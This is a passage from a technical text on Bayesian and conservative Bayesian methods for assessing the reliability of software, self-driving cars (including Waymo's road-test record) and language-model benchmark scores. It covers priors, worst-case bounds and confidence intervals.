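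A large language model is too complex to be expected to perform perfectly at everything. Assigning some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero is more reasonable for a narrowly defined failure, such as acting on a hidden goal, because the model may have no such goal.

Perfect software passes every test. Let $M_n$ be the average chance that imperfect software passes $n$ tests, weighted by the assessor's beliefs about its pfd. Bayes's rule then gives the posterior probability of perfection as

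$$\theta^*=\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)M_n}.$$

Suppose the assessor starts at 50% and sees 1,000 clean tests. The result depends on how she spread the other 50%.

| Belief about the pfd if the software is imperfect | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Posterior probability of perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| Jeffreys | 1.8% | 0.98 |
| Log-uniform, cut off at $10^{-5}$ | 35% | 0.74 |
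| Constrained noninformative, mean 0.001 | 58% | 0.63 |
| Log-uniform, cut off at $10^{-8}$ | 59% | 0.63 |
| Exactly one in a million | 99.9% | 0.500 |

For the uniform prior, $M_n$ is $1/(n+1)$, and for the Jeffreys prior it is close to $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$. The uniform prior looked pessimistic for estimating how often a system fails, but here it gives the most optimistic result in the table. It puts nearly all its weight on failure rates that a thousand tests would expose, so passing them all strongly favors perfection. The same reversal affects forecasts of future failures. An assessor who picks the uniform prior out of caution therefore gets an optimistic answer. If she thinks that any remaining fault would rarely cause a failure, the tests give her almost no evidence about perfection.

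An improper prior gives no answer when an analyst compares perfection with imperfection, because its density contains an arbitrary constant $c$ that multiplies only the imperfect side and stays in the result. If she only estimates a rate, $c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes's rule and cancels.

Suppose software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the prior for its hourly failure rate is the Jeffreys prior, $c\lambda^{-1/2}$. Then $M_n$ becomes $c\sqrt{\pi/T}$, where $T$ is the running time. With $c=1$ and a prior probability of perfection of 0.5, the posterior probability is 0.95 if time is measured in hours, 0.999 in seconds and 0.16 in years. The result depends on the unit because the prior is improper, which leaves $c$ arbitrary. The comparison between priors for the Mars lander's spore counts had the same fault. The Jeffreys prior for a pfd is proper,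 so its row in the table is still valid.

### Reporting the worst prior

In 2011 a group that included Littlewood introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for assessors who cannot defend any complete prior. Zhao and colleagues apply it to the possibility that software is perfect, meaning that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is zero. The assessor states only what she can justify, for instance a 50% probability that the software is perfect and a 5% probability that its pfd exceeds 0.001. She does not specify how the remaining 45% is distributed between zero and 0.001, so infinitely many priors fit her statements.

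CBI looks for the one that gives the lowest posterior probability of perfection. This is the prior under which imperfect software passes the tests as often as her statements allow. The 45% therefore goes just above zero, where software almost never fails. The 5% goes to 0.001, the lowest value open to it, where software passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time. The total probability of a clean record is $0.5+0.45+0.05\times0.37$, or 0.968, and the posterior is $0.5/0.968$, or 0.516. In general, if she gives probability $x$ to pfds above $y$, the worst case is

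$$\theta^*=\frac{\theta}{1-x+x(1-y)^n}.$$

Even an infinite number of failure-free tests would only raise the figure to 0.526, because no test can distinguish perfect software from software that almost never fails. Zhao and colleagues call this result disappointing and try to improve it by discarding priors that they think no reasonable assessor would hold. They argue that an assessor might believe there is some chance that the pfd is exactly zero, but would hardly believe there is a 20% chance that it is exactly 0.1234.

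They illustrate this by requiring the belief about imperfect software to be a beta distribution. That alone achieves little, because the worst case is then a U-shaped curve with peaks at 0 and 1, which gives a posterior of 0.527 after 1,000 tests. They rule out such curves by also requiring both parameters to be at least 1. The worst-case posterior is then 0.589 after 1,000 tests, 0.842 after 10,000 and 0.978 after 100,000.

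This last step excludes both U-shaped curves and curves with a single peak at zero, including the constrained noninformative priors that nuclear analysts use for pumps. A beta distribution with $\alpha=1/2$ that satisfies the assessor's original statements gives 0.90 after 100,000 tests instead of 0.978. Beta(0.015, 1) also fits those statements, to within rounding, and has no peak at 1, but gives only 0.55. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that an imperfect system's pfd is not concentrated near zero, which the tests cannot check. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that a regulator could reasonably reject the beta family.

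CBI gives more useful results for other claims. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reviews its use for the expected pfd, and researchers have also applied it to road tests of self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.001. Before any tests, the worst expected pfd is 0.10, because the other 10% of the probability could all be on software that fails every time. After 1,000 clean tests it is 0.00104, close to the uniform prior's figure. The worst prior now puts 90% of the probability at 0.001 and 10% at about 0.002, where software is bad enough to raise the expected pfd but still has a fair chance of passing the tests. More tests will not bring the figure below 0.001, because the assessor has not said how much better than 0.001 the software might be.

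### A general solution

Until recently, researchers had to find the worst prior separately for each combination of beliefs and claim. Salako and Muhammad published a general solution for one common type of problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (November 2025). In this type of problem, the assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into as many intervals as she likes and states the probability that the pfd lies in each. The solution gives the lowest probability, given these beliefs and her test record, that the software will handle the next $m$ demands correctly.

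The worst prior puts each interval's probability on a single point. If $k$ tests have produced no failures, a critical value $y_*$ determines where the points go. An interval below $y_*$ has its probability at its upper end, an interval above $y_*$ at its lower end, and the interval that contains $y_*$ at $y_*$ itself. The probability therefore crowds as close to $y_*$ as the assessor's statements permit. The value satisfies

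$$\phi^*=(1-y_*)^m\,\frac{m+k}{k},$$

where $\phi^*$ is the worst-case probability of handling all $m$ demands. Since $\phi^*$ also follows from Bayes's rule once the points are in place, the analyst only has to solve for one unknown instead of searching through all possible priors. Salako and Muhammad also solve the case where some tests failed, which needs two critical values.

After 1,000 clean tests, the assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.001 has a worst-case probability of 0.36 for 1,000 more successes, with $y_*$ at 0.0017. If she can also justify a 50% probability that the pfd is at most 0.0001, this probability rises to 0.75. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.71, so a CBI result can be higher than one from a standard noninformative prior. The result is conservative only relative to the beliefs she put in, and the method does not correct for overconfidence in them. As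 she adds finer statements that agree with some complete prior, the worst case approaches the result from that prior.

### Priors that nobody believes

One objection is that Bayesian inference is supposed to update somebody's beliefs, and no engineer believes the pfd must be one of two or three exact numbers. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, and that the worst prior is only a cautious reading of them. An assessor who finds that prior absurd can say what is wrong with it and add a constraint. Zhao and colleagues insist that she do so before she sees the test results, since discarding priors because of their inconvenient consequences would defeat the purpose.

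The reply works if everyone treats the result as a bound. In the example above, the probability of 1,000 more successes is at least 0.36 for anyone who accepts the assessor's statement and the independence of the tests, whatever else they believe. The reply works less well when a PRA uses the bound as an estimate. The worst prior for perfection moves probability towards a pfd of zero, while the worst prior for the expected pfd keeps it away from zero. If a PRA uses both figures for the same software, no single set of beliefs supports both. A poor bound is also hard to interpret. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, describes an assessor whose result misses its target and who cannot tell whether the software is unreliable or the method is too pessimistic.

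Popov also confirmed that the conservative assumptions remain conservative as long as no failures occur, but found that they may make predictions optimistic once failures do. For example, Littlewood and Rushby's result for two channels conservatively assumes that if the simple channel is imperfect, it fails whenever the complex one does. If the complex channel then fails in a test and the simple one works, the assumption implies that the simple channel is perfect, so the pair can never fail. An assessor who chose her assumptions for a record without failures should recheck them before applying them to a record with failures.

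Noninformative priors do not solve the problem when data are this scarce. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) conclude that for such problems "there are no believable 'ignorance' priors". They propose looking for more evidence to put into the prior instead.

### What earlier systems add

That evidence comes from a company's earlier products. Suppose the company has built several similar systems with the same team and methods, and each has handled many demands without a failure. The 2018 paper treats each system as a random draw from all those the company's process can produce. The unknown is now the share of those possible systems that are perfect.

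In a simplified example, every imperfect system has a pfd of 0.001. The assessor has a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the company's systems are perfect, and a 10% doubt that at least 99% are. If ten earlier systems have each passed 10,000 tests, CBI reduces the 5% doubt to 2.1%. With fifty such systems, it falls to 0.05%. If each of the ten systems had passed a million tests instead, the doubt would still be 2.1%, because 10,000 tests were already enough to expose almost any system with a pfd of 0.001. But if imperfect systems have a pfd of one in a million, ten systems that have each passed 10,000 tests lower the doubt only from 5% to 4.96%.

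A more realistic version assumes no particular pfd for imperfect systems. In this version, ten clean records can raise the assessor's doubt from 5% to 5.7% if she gives only one statement about the share of systems that are perfect and one about the share that are imperfect but pass their tests. Clean records are evidence against a process that makes unreliable systems, but in the worst case the process that best explains them makes many very reliable but imperfect systems and slightly fewer perfect ones than she expected.

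One can fix this by adding a second statement about the share of perfect systems and a firm upper limit on the share that are imperfect but pass. The final doubt then depends heavily on the limit. Zhao and colleagues imagine a regulator and a plant operator who have evidence from fifty earlier systems and whose initial doubts are between 5% and 10%. If they nearly agree on the limit, at 0.0095 and 0.0098, the final doubt is between 0.05% and 0.12%. If their limits are 0.0091 and 0.098, it is between 0.05% and 11%, so the more sceptical party can end up with more doubt than before. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that fifty comparable systems are unlikely to exist in practice.

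Often there is just one earlier system, which the new one replaces. Littlewood and colleagues show that using an assessor's beliefs about the old system's pfd as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if she is certain that the new system is at least as good. Suppose her beliefs about the old system follow Beta(0.9, 900), with a mean of about 0.001. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, that prior gives an expected pfd of 0.0000089. The worst case consistent with her beliefs about both systems is 0.000026, about three times as high.

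By being certain that the new system is better, she replaces a fault that the tests would have found with one that they may miss. If the new system were as bad as an old one with a pfd of 0.001, it would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 tests. But if it is a partial improvement, with a pfd of 0.000036, it has about one chance in 40 of passing them all. If she is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the worst case is 0.000114, about 13 times the naive figure. AI developers who regard each new model as an improvement on the last face the same problem if they use the old model's record as a prior.

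### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the result of one test has no influence on the next. Software can violate this, since a run of similar inputs may all trigger the same fault. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor include her doubts about independence. They use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz with two unknowns, the pfd $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that another failure follows a failure. The chance of $n$ clean tests is

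$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda=x$, the tests are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures cluster, with long runs of passed tests between them. Software with a pfd of 0.01 would pass 1,000 independent tests about once in 23,000 attempts, but with $\lambda=0.9$ it would pass all 1,000 tests 36% of the time. If $\lambda=1$, the software either fails every test or passes every test, so 1,000 tests provide no more evidence than one.

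Salako and Zhao ask the assessor for a continuous prior for the pfd and her probabilities that the tests are positively or negatively correlated. They then calculate her lowest possible confidence that the pfd is below a target. If she has no doubt that the tests are independent, this is the ordinary Bayesian confidence. After 1,000 tests without a failure, allowing a 1% chance of positive correlation in their formula lowers her confidence in a pfd below 0.001 from 63% to about 6% under the uniform prior, and from 84% to about 54% under the Jeffreys prior. Their analysis of a nuclear protection system suggests that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

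This drop is partly due to the assessor giving a probability for positive correlation but no limit on its strength, so the worst case assumes total correlation. If she could show that failures tend to come in twos and threes, she could set an upper limit on $\lambda$ and keep more confidence. Still, she would need a good reason to use the ordinary calculation, which treats her 1% doubt as zero.

Tests are usually treated as independent because the system returns to the same state between demands. A language model does so if every test starts a new conversation, but an agent that keeps files or notes from earlier tasks may not. Even with new conversations, a thousand prompts made by varying twenty templates are not a thousand independent draws from the operational profile. A fault that none of the templates triggers could still cause frequent failures in real use.

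## Self-driving cars: one road-test record under several priors

Self-driving cars rely on neural networks, so their developers cannot prove the whole design correct, and much of the evidence for safety comes from driving on public roads. Even a good car has crashes, including some that are other drivers' fault and occasionally fatal ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to road-test records that include failures, and compares it with a classical calculation and two standard priors. Its main figures had appeared a year earlier in a conference paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019).

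The unknown is the probability of a fatality per mile (pfm). It works like a probability of failure on demand, with each mile as one demand. The calculations assume that pfm is the same for every mile and that the outcomes of different miles are independent. The benchmark is the 2013 figure for American drivers, $1.09\times10^{-8}$, or about one death in 92 million miles.

### Miles without a fatality

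In a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Their answer, 275 million miles, agrees with the Rule of Three. A fleet more dangerous than human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatality. A Bayesian who reports 95% confidence means instead that, given the record, there is a 95% probability that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. Reaching that probability takes the same distance under the uniform prior and about 176 million miles under the Jeffreys prior.

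For CBI, the assessor states two beliefs. The first is a probability $\theta$ that the engineers achieved their goal of a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a pfm of at most $\epsilon=1.09\times10^{-10}$. The second is that the pfm cannot be below $10^{-15}$, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

For the claim that the pfm is at most $p$, the worst prior puts the whole of $\theta$ at $\epsilon$, the highest rate that her first belief allows, and the other $1-\theta$ just above $p$, where the claim is false but the car has the best chance of a clean record. At a rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ miles without a fatality is about $e^{-pn}$, so after such a record the odds in favour of the claim are

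$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\epsilon)n}.$$

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the required distance is

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand starts with odds of 9 to 1, and the record only has to multiply them by 2.1. For one who is 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the record has to multiply them by 171. Every 64 million clean miles doubles the odds.

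| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical (RAND) | 275 million |
| Uniform prior | 275 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 million |
| CBI, 90% sure of the engineering goal | 69 million |
| CBI, 50% sure | 273 million |
| CBI, 10% sure | 476 million |

The classical figure is therefore close to what CBI requires of somebody who is 50% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The 69 million figure is much lower because it applies to somebody who starts at 90% confidence, which the test only has to raise to 95%. Somebody who started at 95% would not need a test at all. A regulator who doubts the result should first ask what justifies the 90%.

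The required distance grows without limit as the claim approaches the engineering goal, so the method is more practical for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for farms or industrial sites, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. An assessor who is 90% sure the vehicle meets the goal needs about 830 failure-free miles to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 in the classical calculation.

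### Where a 90% prior could come from

Zhao and colleagues want $\theta$ to rest on evidence from before the road tests. Their main proposed source of evidence is a separate safety subsystem that monitors the neural networks and stops the car when something goes wrong. Such a subsystem can be simple enough to work without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor can then draw on the record of earlier verified systems, as with protection software.

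Formal verification of a neural network can also help an assessor set $\theta$ and $\epsilon$. A verification tool may prove that a network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. The assessor still has to estimate how often the inputs met in real driving fall inside the verified regions. Suppose she is 90% confident that the network answers correctly throughout those regions and that they contain all but one in 10,000 of the inputs it will meet. She is then 90% confident that its failure probability is at most 0.0001, which gives her both values. In 2020 Zhao also helped develop a safety framework that used CBI in the safety case for deep-learning systems.

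The invented figure of 0.0001 per input is far higher than $10^{-10}$ per mile, and the gap is even wider because a car processes many inputs in each mile. Most wrong answers do not kill anybody, but an assessor would need evidence about the rest of the car to estimate how many do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how to justify beliefs as strong as their example requires.

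Another approach is to extrapolate from the car's own improvement. During supervised road tests, a human safety driver takes over when the car gets into difficulty, and companies report these "disengagements". In the 2019 paper, Zhao and his co-authors fitted software reliability growth models, which project falling failure rates forward, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. The forecasts were useful for planning tests, but they advise against using them directly to judge safety. Nervous drivers take over unnecessarily, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed. As the car improves, its driver may also trust it more and react later, which could reduce disengagements without making the car safer. A downward trend also does not show that the latest update was an improvement. An assessor could turn a forecast into a prior only if the model's "99% confidence" predictions had proved right about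 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked that.

### After a death

The methods' results differ much more when the record includes fatalities. Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles needed for 95% confidence in each of two claims. In the first case, the fleet has had 43 fatalities and the claim is a pfm 20% below the human rate. In the second, it has had one fatality and the claim is a pfm of $4.12\times10^{-9}$, about 62% below the human rate.

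| Method | 1 fatality, pfm at most $4.12\times10^{-9}$ | 43 fatalities, pfm at most $8.72\times10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.24 billion miles | 4.97 billion miles |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| CBI, 90% sure of the engineering goal | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical row is not comparable with the others because both of its figures match a standard formula for a different claim, namely that a fleet whose true rate equals the column heading is safer than human drivers. It is easier to show that the rate is below the human rate of $1.09\times10^{-8}$ than below $4.12\times10^{-9}$. The formula also relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for a single event. Under the uniform prior, one death in 243 million miles gives only 74% confidence in human-level safety. An exact classical bound for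 the claims in the column headings needs the same distances as the uniform prior.

The CBI figures are large because a death changes which prior is the worst. Before, the 90% sat at $\epsilon$. Now it moves down to the floor of $10^{-15}$, where a fatality is almost impossible, so that a single death counts against the safe hypothesis as heavily as her beliefs allow. With $k$ deaths and a floor of $p_l$, the required distance is approximately

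$$n=\frac{1}{p}\left[k\ln\frac{p}{p_l}+\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right].$$

The required distance depends heavily on the floor, $p_l$, the figure the assessor probably thought about least. Each tenfold reduction in $p_l$ adds about 0.6 billion miles in the case with one death and 11 billion in the case with 43. If she set no floor, no distance would be enough.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra miles serve public safety, since CBI avoids hidden optimistic assumptions in the prior. But 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles is a rate 16 times lower than the claim. A fleet with a true death rate ten times lower than that of human drivers would never satisfy this assessor, and further driving would eventually push her worst-case confidence towards zero. A long enough record ordinarily outweighs the prior, but it cannot here because she said nothing about rates between the engineering goal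 and the claim, so the worst-case prior gives them no probability. The data can only shift probability between a nearly perfect car and one that just misses the claim. She could fix this by giving some probability to the rates in between before the tests start.

The same effect appears when a fleet has its first death. Suppose that the assessor who was 90% sure has reached 95% confidence in human-level safety after 69 million clean miles. If somebody then dies, she needs about 1.5 billion more clean miles to regain that confidence. An assessor with a uniform prior, who had needed 275 million miles to reach 95% confidence, would need another 160 million.

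### A new version of the software

Developers often update a car's software during testing, so an assessor has to judge how much the old version's record counts for the new one. Zhao and colleagues let her state a probability $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city, if she states the probability that the new streets are no more dangerous.

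There are now two unknown rates, and the worst prior allows three cases. The first, with probability $\theta+\phi-1$, is that both versions meet the engineering goal. The second, with probability $1-\theta$, is that both just miss the required rate. The third, with probability $1-\phi$, is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the required rate. The old version's clean record is no evidence against the third case, because an almost perfect version would be expected to have a clean record.

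Suppose again that she was 90% sure of the engineering goal and that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, the old version's full record counts for it and it needs no further tests. If she is 99% sure, it needs 19 million miles of its own without a fatality. If she is 80% sure, it needs between 170 and 180 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed with no earlier record to count.

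She needs more evidence even though she already has more than before, because she no longer has a 90% belief that this version meets the goal. Her statements guarantee only a 70% belief, and starting from there with no earlier record would take about 194 million miles. The old version's 69 million miles reduce that by only about a tenth. A longer record would not help much either. At 80%, the requirement never falls below about 160 million miles. Once the old version has driven more than about 360 million miles, the requirement starts to rise again, because such a good record suggests that the old version was better than the new one could be expected to be.

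At 99%, about 93 million clean miles with the old version would be enough to put the new version on the road with no tests of its own. This creates the opposite danger, because the decision would rest on the assessor's 99%.

### The wrong worst case

An assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one quantity to estimate another can get a dangerously optimistic answer. Zhao and colleagues show this with two quantities, the confidence that the pfm is below a bound and the expected pfm. The danger is easy to see when the test is short.

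Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the car meets the engineering goal, and the fleet then drives 1,000 miles without a fatality. So few miles provide practically no evidence about a rate of one death in 92 million miles. The correct worst prior puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, and her confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver stays at 90%.

For the expected pfm, the worst prior puts the 10% at about one death in 1,000 miles. A car that bad still has a fair chance of completing the test without a death. The worst expected rate after the test is about one death in 25,000 miles. If she calculates her confidence with this prior, which seems more pessimistic, the clean record becomes good evidence against such a bad car, and her confidence rises to 96%. She would then declare the car as safe as a human driver after 1,000 miles.

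The reverse mistake, using the prior that is worst for confidence to calculate the expected pfm, is at least as bad. After 1,000 miles, that prior gives an expected pfm of $1.2\times10^{-9}$, which looks nine times better than human drivers, but the correct worst case is about 33,000 times higher. Probabilistic risk assessments usually multiply expected rates, so an analyst who reuses a prior from a confidence calculation can make this mistake without noticing.

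### One failure rate for every road

All these calculations treat the car as a black box with a single pfm, whether it is driving on an empty motorway or through a crowded junction in the rain. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this can make even CBI optimistic. He splits driving into operating conditions, each with its own prior for the failure rate, and adds a prior for the share of miles driven in each condition. The overall pfm is the average of these rates, weighted by the shares.

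His example has five driving conditions. The worst has an expected rate of 0.0066 accidents per mile and is initially expected to make up 10% of driving. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in the worst condition. This accident-free record lowers the expected rate in that condition to 0.0047 but raises the condition's expected share of driving to 23%. As a result, the overall expected rate rises from about 0.0023 to about 0.0025, even though there were no accidents.

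The table gives the resulting confidence that the overall rate is low enough.

| | Rate at most 0.002 | Rate at most 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 41% | 82% |
| Black box with a complete prior | 56% | 91% |
| CBI, as Popov calculates it | 54% | 93% |
| Separate rates for each condition | 36% | 76% |

Popov's CBI figures are too high. For the first column, he puts the whole 41% at a rate of 0.001, although his own prior gives only a 2.8% probability to rates that low. In the second column, his CBI figure of 93% exceeds the 91% from one consistent prior, which is impossible for a worst case over all consistent priors. When each part of the probability stays within the limits his prior sets, CBI gives about 42% and 86%. These are still above his own results, so his main point holds. A black-box calculation cannot become more pessimistic after a clean record, although an assessor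 sometimes should become more pessimistic.

Whether her estimate should rise in this case depends on why the cars drove where they did. Popov's model treats the test miles as a sample of future driving. If customers use the car in difficult conditions more than expected, the estimate should rise. But if engineers chose difficult roads on purpose, the 127 miles are not evidence of how customers will use the car. If she then keeps the original shares, the same 500 miles lower the expected rate to about 0.0020. Popov's model would instead raise it, penalising a developer for testing where testing is most valuable.

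A second dispute is about how much evidence driving in one condition provides about safety in another. Popov assumes that it provides none, so 100 accident-free miles in sunshine leave the estimate for rain unchanged. The black-box model in effect counts every mile as if the car had driven it in all conditions at once. Popov notes that the truth may lie between these extremes, since a single fault can cause accidents in several conditions, and that his assumption of independence needs checking. His examples are also contrived, because he knew of no public record with miles and accidents for each condition. Even if his model needs changing, such a record would let a company moving to a new city reweight its old results and test only the conditions where it has little evidence.

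### What the log leaves out

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine missing detail in the failure record. They assess only the car's safety monitor, which checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A coarse log records only the total number of failures, while a detailed log also records the type of each one.

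To record the kind of failure, analysts need to know what happens if the monitor does not brake. They can observe this when the monitor lets a manoeuvre go ahead. When it brakes, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad accept that these reconstructions depend on a model, but assume that the analysts' judgments are correct.

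Without failures, the two logs lead to the same conclusion. After one failure, the result depends on how the assessor expressed her belief that no monitor is perfect. Suppose she set a floor only for the total failure probability, and the failure was a needless intervention. One prior that fits her beliefs puts all her confidence in a monitor that never intervenes needlessly and very rarely makes the other mistake. The failure rules out that monitor, so her worst-case confidence falls to zero and no further testing can restore it. With the coarse log, she could have regained her confidence after a finite number of clean decisions. Salako and Muhammad conclude that even cautious use of coarse data can be dangerously optimistic.

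The size of the effect depends more on the floor than on the log. They also solve the problem for an assessor who sets a floor of $10^{-15}$ for each kind of failure separately. By their formulas, an assessor who has seen 69 million clean decisions before the failure needs about 1.42 billion more with the coarse log and 1.50 billion more with the detailed one, a difference of only 6%. As with the 43 fatalities, an assessor who wants to learn from failures has to think about the lowest rates she considers possible, and she has to do so for each kind of failure the log distinguishes.

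### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when Zhao and his co-authors wrote in 2020. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That was just short of RAND's 275 million, and the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

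The record is not free of deaths, however. *Data*, a report from a Tucson news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. His was the only death in the federal crash reports for Waymo between June 2025 and May 2026. For one such death over the whole 271.3 million miles, the table gives the confidence, under the priors already described, that the pfm is no higher than the human rate of 2013.

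| Prior | No deaths counted | One death counted |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 79% |
| Jeffreys | 98% | 88% |
| CBI, 90% sure of the engineering goal | 99.4% | 0.002% |
| CBI, 10% sure | 67% | 0.00002% |

It is unclear whether the motorcyclist's death should count against Waymo. The national figure includes deaths regardless of fault, which is a reason to include it. But a fatal crash between two vehicles adds one death to the national total and appears in both vehicles' records, so counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo car against Waymo is too harsh. The CBI assessor's verdict depends entirely on this decision. It matters less under the two standard priors, though it still determines whether the fleet reaches 95% under the Jeffreys prior. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

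The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. This implies about 185 such crashes, enough that the rates under the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by less than half a percent. For serious or fatal crashes, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. Even with only three, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.8 under the uniform prior and 7.0 under Jeffreys. Both bounds are far below 58, so the choice of prior would not change the conclusion.

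The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of doubt. Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports and adds a 32% correction for injury crashes that drivers never report. Without the correction, the reduction would be roughly three quarters instead of 82%. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found fewer crashes. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind drivers normally report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower. The institute could not make this comparison for other companies because they do not have to publish their driverless mileage.

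The institute's results also support Popov's complaint about averages. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives them by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, on a small sample. A company with most of its miles in Phoenix could report an excellent overall figure that is a poor guide to how its cars would do in the next city.

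Some miles also expose fewer people to harm than others. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from the state regulator's data that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car that crashes can injure only people outside it, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. The injury rate per mile therefore makes a passenger's trip look safer than it is. Empty miles cannot explain the whole gap between Waymo and human drivers, since Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

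To extend the injury record to deaths, we would also have to assume that Waymo's injury crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers. A rare fault that is harmless at city speeds could make that assumption false on faster roads. Waymo's safety figures cover only city streets, but the company had also begun carrying passengers on freeways. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no crashes of that kind in Phoenix, so neither the crash record nor the city miles would have revealed the problem.

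## Language-model benchmarks: flat priors and sets of priors

A benchmark is a fixed set of graded questions or tasks, and developers usually report a language model's result as a single percentage. The choice of prior should matter less for benchmarks than for robotaxi deaths, because models fail benchmark questions far more often than robotaxis kill people. But benchmarks for difficult skills are often small because good questions are expensive. CUAD, a test of understanding contracts, has only 510 documents and cost about $2 million to build. AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use to test models, has 15 questions.

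### Error bars on twenty questions

Evaluators who report any uncertainty mostly rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If a model answers a share $\hat\theta$ of $N$ questions correctly, the usual 95% interval for its true accuracy is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}.$$

For 17 correct answers out of 20, the bell-curve interval runs from 69% to 101%, which includes impossible values. For 20 out of 20, the square root is zero, so the interval has no width, which would mean that 20 questions had established the model's accuracy exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results, on AIME and on a 20-question test of tool use. A uniform prior gives 64% to 95% for the first score and 84% to 99.9% for the second. The Jeffreys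 prior would raise the second interval's lower limit from 84% to about 88%, so switching between these standard priors matters less here than replacing the bell curve with either of them.

Bowyer and her colleagues' simulations would be a natural place to look for the size of the problem in general.

They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results from each at four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained it only 92.5% of the time. Uniform-prior intervals and the Wilson interval, a classical formula for proportions, both came close to their stated level at every size.

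The Bayesian intervals were almost certain to pass this test because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. When the two match, a 95% interval is mathematically guaranteed to contain the truth 95% of the time on average. The paper's reruns with other true accuracies are more informative. Some used accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and others used accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. With the clustered accuracies, the uniform prior made the intervals too wide, but adding questions soon corrected this. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the bell curve.

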